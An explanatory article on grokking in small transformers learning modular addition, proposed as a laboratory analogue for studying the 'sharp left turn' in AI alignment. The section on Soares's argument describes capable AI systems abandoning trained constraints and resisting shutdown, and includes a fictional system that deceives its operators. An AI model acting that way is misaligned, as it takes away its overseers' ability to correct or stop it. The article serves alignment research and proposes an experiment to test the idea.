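# Grokking as a laboratory analogue of the sharp left turn

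## What are grokking and the sharp left turn?

Grokking is a pattern in how some neural networks learn. A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting many numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a set of examples. A network that groks memorizes its examples early in training but fails on new ones. Much later, when further training seems to have no effect, its score on new examples rises steeply, often from almost nothing to almost perfect.

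The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an AI system's abilities extend far beyond what its developers trained it to do, but its alignment does not extend with them. Alignment here means the system's disposition to pursue what the developers intend and to respect the limits they set. Nate Soares argued for this prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

Nobody could safely produce a sharp left turn to study it. Grokking might serve as a laboratory model because it also involves a long period of little apparent change followed by a marked change in what the system can do, and it happens in networks small enough to train on a single graphics processor. Researchers could teach a small network a rule before it groks, then check whether it still follows the rule afterwards.

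### Modular addition and the delayed rise

The word "grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means understanding something so profoundly that one merges with it, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the name to a behavior they found in small networks at OpenAI. They had trained the networks to fill in tables of simple mathematical operations, including modular addition, which has since become the standard example.

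Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Both inputs run from 0 to 96, so there are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, and all the answers fit in a square table. The experimenters train the network on a random selection of entries, called the training set, whose share of the whole table is the data fraction. The remaining entries form the test set, which shows whether the network can do more than repeat stored answers.

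Power and colleagues compared the task to a Sudoku puzzle. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 is next to 6, or even that 5 is a quantity. It can learn how the symbols relate only from the table entries in which they occur. Random guessing gets about one answer in 97 right, or roughly 1%.

Their best-known training curve comes from division modulo 97, a task closely related to addition. For a prime p, dividing nonzero numbers modulo p is the same as subtracting modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. The network was a two-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind today's language models, and it trained on half of the division table. In fewer than 1,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of all the weights, it answered nearly all its training questions correctly. Its accuracy on the test questions stayed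 close to chance until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to match its training accuracy.

The test loss, which grows when a network gives confident wrong answers, was even less promising. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. An engineer checking at step 50,000 would have found a network that had memorized its training examples and was getting worse on the rest, and would have had good reason to stop the run.

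Power and colleagues found this kind of delay typical of all their operations when the fraction of data used for training was close to the smallest at which the network generalized in the time allowed. With more data, the training and test scores rose more nearly together. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its examples but never generalized within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

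Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then rose to near 100%. This happened consistently in five runs with different random starting weights. They also found that the trained network computes its answers by turning numbers into rotations about a circle.

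Grokking can occur when the training set is a tiny fraction of the possible examples. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, produced it in five-digit addition with 700 examples out of some ten billion possible pairs. They also found that a network with plentiful data still improves suddenly at modular addition, but on the training and test questions at once, whereas scarce data delays the improvement on the test questions.

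*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) divides grokking into memorization, a plateau and generalization, and identifies the plateau as the puzzling phase. The training loss is close to zero by then, so the training examples barely change the weights, and the puzzle is what moves the network from storing answers to computing them.

In the runs by Nanda and colleagues, much of the answer is weight decay, a training pressure that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The overall size of the weights is the parameter norm, written ‖θ‖, where θ stands for all the weights together; it is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the textbook version of the method, training minimizes the sum

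loss + λ‖θ‖²

in place of the loss alone, and the number λ sets the strength of the pressure. Both Nanda's group and, in most of their runs, Power's group used a variant called AdamW, which subtracts a fixed proportion of each weight directly. With their settings (a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1) the proportion is one thousandth per step. At that rate, a weight that does nothing to lower the training loss shrinks to half its size in about 700 steps. A network can fit its training set by storing the answers or by computing them, and weight decay favors whichever method does the job with smaller weights.

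### Soares's argument

The sharp left turn concerns much larger systems. Soares expects that some team will eventually train a system that generalizes well enough, and far enough outside its training, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. By then it could threaten the whole world more or less on its own. The forecast does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself. Soares has in mind a generality like that of humans, who far outperform other animals without having redesigned their own brains.

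Soares argues that abilities spread so far because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares this structure to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for anything else one might count. Training on almost any hard task therefore pulls a system towards the same way of thinking, as a bowl guides a marble to the bottom wherever one drops it. Soares calls this an attractor well.

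The structure at the bottom of the well determines how a system pursues a goal, but not which goal it pursues. Soares calls the goal a free parameter. Two systems could reason equally well while pursuing very different goals, and no comparable well draws a system's goals towards those of its developers. Soares gives the example of evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproductive success but produced people who invented condoms.

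Good behavior might not spread along with ability, and Soares argues further that ability undermines it. A system can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running, so a capable system has an incentive to avoid shutdown almost whatever its goal is. A trained habit of accepting shutdown, or of keeping side effects small, then gets in the way of the goal, and Soares expects the system to abandon the habit.

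In one fictional example, staff at a company called OpenMind train AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft*. The systems also learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It had been trained not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this training carries over well because it improved the system's reasoning. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and the system begins to resist, using deception where it helps.

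On this account, OpenMind's good results before the turn were real but gave the staff very little information. Soares expects systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn while the underlying difficulty remains. He supports his case mainly by analogy and admits to summarizing the central point "instead of arguing for it." The post contains no measurements that could settle the matter for a reader who doubts the analogies, which is part of the reason an experiment is appealing.

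In a follow-up post, Soares distinguished two problems at the turn. Alignment generalizes less well than capabilities do, and the turn is also likely to break alignment properties the system already had. These would look different in a test, since a rule might still hold in familiar cases but not extend to new ones, or it might stop holding even where training had established it.

### Splitting the forecast into claims

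Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, tried to make the forecast more concrete by breaking it into three claims:

1. "Capabilities will generalize far (i.e., to many domains)."
2. "Alignment techniques that worked previously will fail during this transition."
3. "Humans can't intervene to prevent or align this transition."

They use "generalizing" to mean performing well in new domains that training did not target, without tuning for each domain. They add two optional parts to the claim about capabilities: that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time, and that they do so in "a discrete phase transition" rather than continuously. Either would raise the risk, but because both are optional, a version of the sharp left turn in which abilities spread gradually still fits their scheme.

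They expect alignment techniques to fail because a new system may get its abilities from something new, or may jump to a qualitatively higher level by scaling up the same mechanisms. Methods that suited the earlier system would then no longer apply. Human intervention might also fail. People might miss the transition because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they might notice it but not solve the problem in time. A small laboratory network offers no evidence about how people would respond, but it could bear on whether trained-in properties survive a transition.

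*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists conditions under which safety techniques stop providing safety. One is extreme or discontinuous progress, where a technique works only up to a certain level of capability, or fails when capability jumps suddenly. Another is that systems generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways. The paper claims only that these failures might happen to a given technique, whereas Soares predicts that they will.

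### The proposed experiment

Grokking can be compared to the sharp left turn because one mechanism inside the network takes over from another. Before test accuracy jumps, the network relies mostly on a memorizing circuit, which stores answers to individual training examples. Afterwards it relies on a generalizing circuit, which computes answers by a rule and so works on unseen examples. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar change on a larger scale, in which a system's competence comes from a new source. A constraint that depended on the old circuit might not carry over.

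The task also has practical advantages. Nanda and colleagues have already reverse-engineered the trained network, so researchers could look for the constraint in its weights as well as its answers. The task has only 12,769 possible questions, so a computer can test the network on all of them. This is impossible with a language model, whose possible inputs are effectively endless. Nanda's group was also motivated by safety. Their paper opens with the risk of abrupt new behaviors in larger models, including reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure of its success.

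To run the experiment, one would train a small transformer on modular addition and, before its test accuracy rises, also train it to follow a constraint, such as outputting a "no answer" symbol whenever the first number is 7. Training would continue on ordinary sums until the network groks. One would then test every possible pair of numbers to see whether the constraint still holds, and compare the result with that of a similar network that has not grokked.

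How much grokking experiments could reveal about the sharp left turn depends on how closely the two transitions resemble each other, including in how abrupt they are. Soares cites humans as a sharp change in what animals can do, though Krakovna and colleagues treat a sudden transition as an optional part of the threat. Grokking looks sudden partly because of how it is plotted. In the division experiment of Power and colleagues, validation accuracy climbed from about step 100,000 to nearly step 1,000,000, which looks steep on a logarithmic axis but takes up most of the run on a linear one.

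A sudden change in performance may also follow gradual changes that the performance score doesn't show. Nanda and colleagues built two measures from the network's internal workings that improved continuously before the test score jumped. Krakovna and colleagues propose a similar process for advanced AI, called capability overhang, in which a system improves steadily at many skills but can't make full use of them until it acquires one it lacks. Their example of a missing skill is situational awareness, the system's understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work.

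Grokking also depends on training settings. In a task of combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on about 25 to 30% of the data, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Nanda and colleagues got no grokking without regularization (pressures such as weight decay), whereas Power's group saw it in a division task without weight decay. Soares's attractor well, by contrast, is supposed to draw in systems from many different kinds of training.

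The new capability is much broader in the sharp left turn than in grokking. A network that groks modular addition learns to fill in the missing entries of one table, while the system Soares describes becomes capable in whole sciences.

The remaining property is that something pushes against the constraint. In Soares's argument, the system's own goal does this by giving it an incentive to resist shutdown. A network that adds numbers has no such incentive. The closest equivalent in its training is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, including those that hold the constraint.

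## How does a network move from memorizing answers to computing them?

Weight decay can push a network from storing answers to computing them only if computing takes smaller weights than storing, which depends on how the network computes. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113 and worked out each step of its computation, which uses rotations.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like turning the hand of a clock with 113 marks. Adding 100 and 20 turns the hand 100 marks from the top and then another 20. The hand passes the top once and stops at mark 7, which is 120 modulo 113.

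The network represents each number as a position on five circles, using the cosine and sine of its angle on each circle as coordinates. On the circle with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves its position by k/113 of a full circle, so the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

The computation has three steps:

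1. The embedding, a learned table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb) for each key frequency.
2. The middle layers combine these values using the addition formulas of trigonometry:
 cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
 sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the output layer computes cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc) and adds up the results for the five frequencies. The total is the candidate's score, or logit. The network answers with the candidate that has the highest logit.

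A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1.

The sum 100 + 20 shows how this works. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 lies 14 × 100 = 1,400 steps of 1/113 of a turn from the top. That is 12 full turns and 44 steps over, or 140.2 degrees, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The number 20 lies at 2 full turns and 54 steps, or 172.0 degrees, with cosine −0.990 and sine 0.139. The formulas give:

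cos of the sum = (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) ≈ 0.67
sin of the sum = (0.640)(−0.990) + (−0.768)(0.139) ≈ −0.74

These are the coordinates of step 98, where the number 7 lies on this circle, since 14 × 7 = 98. The candidate 7 therefore scores 0.67² + 0.74², which is 1 apart from rounding.

One circle is not enough, however. The number 15 lies at step 97 on the same circle, right beside 7, and scores 0.998. On the circle with frequency 35, 7 and 15 lie almost opposite each other, and 15 scores −0.990. Adding up all five circles separates the right answer from its rivals:

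| Frequency | Candidate 7 (correct) | Candidate 15 | Candidate 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, none scores higher than 2.59. The five waves all peak together at the correct answer and partly cancel everywhere else. (The table gives the waves equal heights. In the network the heights differ somewhat, which changes the totals but not the principle.)

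Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with that sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the formula leaves out was slightly harmful. They also found ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Deleting only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely.

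Four more networks trained from different random starting weights learned the same procedure, but with other sets of three or four frequencies. Other network designs can learn different procedures for the same task.

### Three phases of training

Because the finished algorithm uses so few frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on it at each point in training. They used a Fourier transform to write the network's logits, taken over all possible questions, as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Then they removed some of the waves and recalculated the loss.

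Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies and a constant term are kept. It is low if the addition circuit can produce the correct answers by itself.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with only the key frequencies removed. It is low if the network can answer its training questions from memory, without the addition circuit. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so they should spread over many frequencies, and removing the five key ones should have little effect on them.

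The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises. The network still answers its training questions correctly, but it increasingly relies on the key frequencies to do so. In all five runs, memorization ended around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. Researchers need the finished network to identify the key frequencies, so the measures are better at explaining a jump afterwards than at forecasting it.

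Test accuracy jumps during cleanup because a working addition circuit is not enough to produce correct answers while the memorizing circuit is still strong. The memorizing circuit has no stored answer for a test question and contributes large, more or less arbitrary scores. Suppose the addition circuit puts the right answer 6 points ahead of a wrong one, while the memorizing circuit puts the wrong one 9 points ahead. The network gives the wrong answer. Once weight decay has shrunk the memorizing circuit's contribution below 6 points, the network gives the right answer, even if the addition circuit has not changed. Accuracy rises sharply because many test questions cross that threshold within a short time. Nanda and colleagues found support for this account when they kept only the key frequencies partway through training. The network then performed better than it did whole, so it had learned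 to generalize before it removed the interference.

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases.

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) showed cleanup more clearly with a simpler task. A network received 30 random digits, each 0 or 1, and had to tell whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were irrelevant. At first the network memorized its 1,200 training sequences, using all 30 digits. Most of its weights then moved smoothly towards a solution that used only the first three, and test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits. The training loss rose slightly just before the jump, as the weights shrank and the network's predicted probabilities became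 slightly less accurate.

The addition circuit forms while the stored answers are still there, and most of the stored material disappears later. In the proposed experiment on constraints, a researcher who checked the constraint only at the start of the jump could therefore miss what happens to it later in the cleanup.

### Why the generalizing circuit wins

The three phases describe what happens, but they don't explain why computing the answers should take smaller weights than storing them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation and derived new predictions from it. (Varma also worked on the breakdown of the sharp left turn into three claims.)

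Their explanation starts from the fact that training continues after a network gets every training question right. The loss depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer, which can always get a little closer to 1. Each candidate's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. In the example of 100 + 20, the right answer's logit is 2.41 higher than the next highest, which makes the right answer about 11 times as probable. Multiplying all the logits by ten would make it about thirty billion times as probable, so the loss keeps pushing the logits up. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay pushes down, and training settles where the two pressures balance.

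Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. Suppose two circuits could each raise the right answer's logit above the others by the same amount, one with a norm of 30 and the other with a norm of 40. The weight decay penalty grows with the square of the norm, so the penalties are in the ratio 900 to 1,600. The network can lower its total loss without becoming less confident by strengthening the lower-norm circuit and weakening the other, even after training accuracy reaches 100%.

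On this theory, three ingredients are enough to produce grokking:

1. The task has two kinds of circuit that do well on the training examples, and only one of them generalizes.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit.
3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

The network memorizes first because memorizing is quicker. As the generalizing circuit develops, training shifts parameter norm to it, and test performance improves.

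To check that these ingredients suffice, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits. Training could only change how strongly each table contributed to the answer. When the memorizing table needed twice as much norm but learned much faster, the simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss. When the generalizing table needed more norm instead, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay. The simulation shows that these ingredients can produce grokking, and the rest of the paper's experiments test whether they do so in a real network.

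In one training run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By about step 1,500, the generalizing circuit's logit had overtaken the memorizing circuit's. The test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. The method for separating the two circuits is crude and tends to overestimate the generalizing one, so the overtaking may have happened somewhat later. The order of events still matches the three phases.

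### The critical dataset size

The theory also explains why the amount of training data matters so much. A memorizing circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so the norm it needs grows with the training set. A circuit that adds already handles new examples correctly, so it needs no extra norm. Memorizing should therefore require less norm than adding when the training set is small, and more when it is large. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two require the same norm.

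Varma and colleagues separately measured the parameter norm that memorizing and generalizing networks need to produce a given logit. They got networks that only memorized by training on random labels, which follow no rule. They got networks that only generalized by using large training sets and keeping the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric algorithm. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the training set in the memorizing networks but stayed the same in the generalizing ones. Results varied a lot between random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

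They used the critical dataset size to predict an effect that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network groks on a large training set and then continues training on a set below the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing, so the network should lose its ability to generalize. They called this ungrokking.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained networks on the whole table of 12,769 sums until the networks answered every sum correctly. They then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten random seeds for each size. Test accuracy fell sharply as the subsets got smaller, from 100% to nearly zero on small enough subsets, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, which penalizes the weights of both circuits alike. Ungrokking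 also appeared in many of nine further tasks.

In ungrokking, a network can lose a rule it has already mastered just because some training examples are removed, even if it sees none that contradict the rule. In the constraint experiment, a constraint that applies to only a few training examples might disappear for the same reason, since the network could handle those examples more efficiently in some other way.

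The other effect, semi-grokking, should appear near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. The network might settle on one of them, or it might end up with a mixture and intermediate test accuracy. Because the theory allows both outcomes, finding a mixture is weaker evidence for it than finding ungrokking.

Semi-grokking was also hard to produce. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended in clear semi-grokking, and one of the runs they show reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully. With 1,532 examples, one network rose to about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then reached 100%. The researchers suspect it had found a more efficient version of the generalizing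 circuit.

The critical size is less definite than the name suggests, and Varma and colleagues call it "an oversimplified concept." One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. A network's starting point therefore affects which circuits it learns and how much data it needs to keep them.

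### Grokking without weight decay

The largest gap in the theory, as Varma and colleagues admit, is that it relies on weight decay, and grokking sometimes happens without any, as it did in Power's division task. They conclude that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that something else also favors the generalizing circuit, perhaps a tendency of gradient descent (the step-by-step method that adjusts the weights) to find simpler solutions even without a penalty. Weight decay would add to that tendency, which would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay gets weaker but does not always disappear. They did not test this idea. Their theory also does not explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. Rival explanations are based on the size of the initial weights or the behavior of the optimizer.

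### Confirmations and revisions since 2025

The accounts of Nanda's group and Varma's group remain standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain grokking through the gradual formation of a circuit and the competition between circuits of different efficiency. They caution that studies have not yet shown that the quantitative results carry over to large language model training, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

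Several recent papers support the three-phase account. One of them, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), attributes the three stages to competition between lowering the loss and weight decay. The network first memorizes. In the next two stages, weight decay removes noise and refines the features into a small number of clean frequencies. One difference from the three-phase account is that these features are already present in rough form when the network memorizes. Memorizing and generalizing may therefore share more mechanisms than the two-circuit account suggests.

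*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the addition table to explain why training finds circles at all, a question the 2023 work left open. For a fixed first number a, the sum is the second number moved along by a places, so changing a only shifts the pattern. Waves are the patterns that keep their frequency when shifted. Early in training, each frequency in a neuron's weights therefore grows almost independently of the others.

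In their simplified two-layer network, a neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output. Within a single frequency, each set grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. If all three sets have the same size x, and one chooses convenient units, this becomes

rate of change of x = x² − λx

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, a frequency that starts at x = 0.01 reaches 0.02 after 50 units of time, 0.1 after 90 and 1 after 99. It barely moves for most of the time and then grows very fast. With weight decay, it grows only if it starts above λ, and otherwise shrinks to nothing. Weight decay thus acts as a survival threshold. The slow start may also be part of the reason why the generalizing circuit takes so long to learn, although the derivation applies only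 while the weights are small.

Results from Wang and colleagues support the idea that weight decay decides the outcome. They trained a network on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training example but got every test question wrong. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it got almost all the test questions right.

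Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the claim that grokking needs slow generalization and fast memorization. They used modular division, with half of the division table as training data, and timed the two processes separately in small transformers of many sizes. For memorization, they measured how long a network took to fit random labels containing as much information as the real ones. For generalization, they measured how long it took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions.

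Small networks generalized without memorizing first, even when they had enough capacity to store every answer. As networks grew, the time to memorize fell sharply, and the time to generalize fell less steeply. Grokking began to occur consistently near the size at which memorization became faster than generalization, though never exactly at that size. Memorization took roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of a network's storage capacity that the labels would fill. That is about 37 epochs if the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 if they fill half.

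The fitted formulas also implied that no size of network would grok consistently for a modulus above about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested grokked in all ten runs. This is good evidence for the third ingredient. It also adds to the account of dataset size, because more data makes memorizing slower as well as less efficient. A test of early constraints would therefore need a large enough network and a small enough modulus for a memorizing phase to occur.

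The effect of more data on the speed of grokking is less settled. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the time to grok is inversely proportional to the data fraction raised to the power 2.04, so increasing the data by 41% halves the time. Doubling the network's width shortens it only by a factor of about 1.2. This power law probably describes training sets well above the critical size, below which the network never generalizes. Varma and colleagues point out that near the critical size, the time rises faster than exponentially as the data shrinks, so a power law cannot hold all the way down to it.

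The most direct challenge to the claim that a cleanup phase driven by weight decay explains grokking comes from *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025). Singh and colleagues trained a network to grok addition modulo 113, then used it to teach a second network addition modulo 107. The second network learned partly from the teacher's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. When trained on only 20% of the modulo 107 addition table, networks without a teacher failed to generalize in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. Networks with a teacher generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while their parameter norm was rising, which Singh and colleagues say refutes the claim.

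The result shows that a network can reach a generalizing solution without weight decay or a shrinking norm. It is weaker evidence about networks that learn from the training examples alone, because the teacher passes on information about a solution it has already found. A rising norm is also compatible with the efficiency theory, which compares circuits that produce logits of the same size, so a network whose logits keep growing can have a rising norm and still use the more efficient circuit. It is also unclear whether the networks were below the theory's critical dataset size. Twenty percent of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs, some of which generalized fully after millions of epochs. The threshold of about 25% that Singh and colleagues observed may partly reflect how long they trained the networks.

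*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether a late rise in test accuracy always means that a network has built a new circuit. In its experiments on reasoning over memorized facts, transformers followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked. Grokking mainly connected memorized facts to existing circuits. Some networks also showed the behavior of grokking without forming the circuit. The evidence for a new circuit in modular addition is much stronger, because Nanda's group took the circuit apart and tested it. Still, a rise in test accuracy would not prove that a network had changed its method, so anyone who trains a constraint into a network before it groks would have to look for the addition circuit in the weights.

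## How sudden is the jump, and can it be seen coming?

Grokking is known for a jump in test accuracy, but the jump usually takes thousands of training steps, and some of its steepness comes from how researchers plot and score it.

### How long the rise takes

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 29 small transformers to add modulo 97 and tested each one every 250 steps. All 29 had memorized their training examples by step 250. They reached 95% test accuracy, which marks the onset of grokking, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Test accuracy averaged 16% at 3,000 steps before onset, 82% at 500 steps before, and 97% at onset. Most of the rise therefore took about 3,000 steps, between a seventh and a half of the time from memorization to onset. Testing every 250 steps would capture this rise over about a dozen tests, while testing only at step 250 and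 at the end would make it look like a jump.

In a simpler network without attention layers, the rise took up even more of the run, with hardly any plateau between memorizing and generalizing. By step 8,000 this network answered about 98% of its training questions correctly but fewer than 5% of its test questions. Its test accuracy was 37% at step 10,000 and reached 95% around step 12,600.

A logarithmic time axis can make such a rise look more sudden. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, the rise takes up the last sixth of a logarithmic plot that starts at step 1, but nine-tenths of a linear one.

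Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, proposed a measure of steepness that does not depend on the axis. They fit the same S-shaped curve to the training accuracy and the test accuracy. The distance between the midpoints gives the delay, and the ratio of the slopes gives the steepness of the test rise relative to the training rise. They tested it on a linear network and on a small network trained to tell whether some digits contained an odd number of 1s, with random digits added as a distraction. In both cases, longer delays went with gentler rises. If that pattern is general, the runs with the longest wait also leave the most time to react once the rise has begun. But the evidence comes from a short workshop paper with two settings, and its explanation for the second network cannot apply to the first, which has no weight decay.

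### What the loss shows

Accuracy only records whether an answer is right. The loss also depends on how strongly the network favors the right answer, so it can change for a long time while accuracy stays flat. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes the jump as abrupt "at least under a particular metric such as accuracy". In a single run plotted in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), test accuracy stays flat and then rises sharply, while the test loss changes from the beginning, as it did in the division experiment.

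In one kind of network, the choice of measure accounts for the whole jump. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. One such network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, from random inputs. The outputs are continuous numbers, so they are never exactly right. The experimenters choose a threshold ε and count an answer as correct if its squared error is below ε. For a network with one output, accuracy then follows directly from the loss L:

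accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives these values:

| Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 times ε | 8% |
| 10 times ε | 25% |
| equal to ε | 68% |
| a quarter of ε | 95% |

If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and the test loss starts at 1 and halves every 1,000 steps, accuracy stays below 8% for the first 26,600 steps and then climbs to 95% in the next 8,600, even though the loss falls at the same rate throughout. Nothing happens to the network when the loss passes ε, because ε is only a threshold that the experimenters chose.

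The delay occurs because the test loss is larger than the training loss and so passes the threshold later. Late in training, both losses shrink at nearly the same rate, but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. With nine input dimensions for every ten examples, the factor is about 380. With plentiful data, it is close to 1 and the delay disappears. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting involves no transition from memorization to understanding.

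That conclusion does not carry over directly to modular addition. Levi and colleagues point out that the exact link between loss and accuracy is peculiar to their model. A network that adds modulo 113 answers with its highest-scoring candidate, so nobody has to choose an error threshold. In the main run by Nanda's group, the test loss stayed high for thousands of epochs and then dropped suddenly, and the researchers could identify the circuit behind the change. The choice of measure probably exaggerates the jump in modular addition without creating it. A linear network would be a poor place to test early constraints, because its accuracy curve looks like grokking but no new mechanism takes over. Researchers have a similar dispute about whether abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger language models are partly products of the scoring.

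### What happens inside during the wait

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, showed that, for some tasks, one can calculate where a network is heading before training starts. Their main task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements give a full answer table of 14,400 entries, and the networks trained on 40% of them. All twenty networks had memorized their examples by step 390. The median grokking step was 64,050, with a range of 27,600 to 160,500.

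A network's embedding assigns a list of numbers to each of the 120 rearrangements. The 120 numbers at any one position in those lists define a point in a 120-dimensional space. From the answer table alone, Jeong and colleagues calculated a 16-dimensional part of this space that contains what a network needs to generalize, which they call the right subspace. (Two such subspaces are tied for the smallest size, and the networks all ended up favoring the same one.) For modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosines and sines that Nanda's group found in a finished network.

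When the researchers confined the embedding to the right subspace from the start, the median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150. Placing the embedding there before training and then leaving it alone worked nearly as well. Shifting the starting embedding towards a random subspace of the same size had no effect, so the benefit came from the particular subspace.

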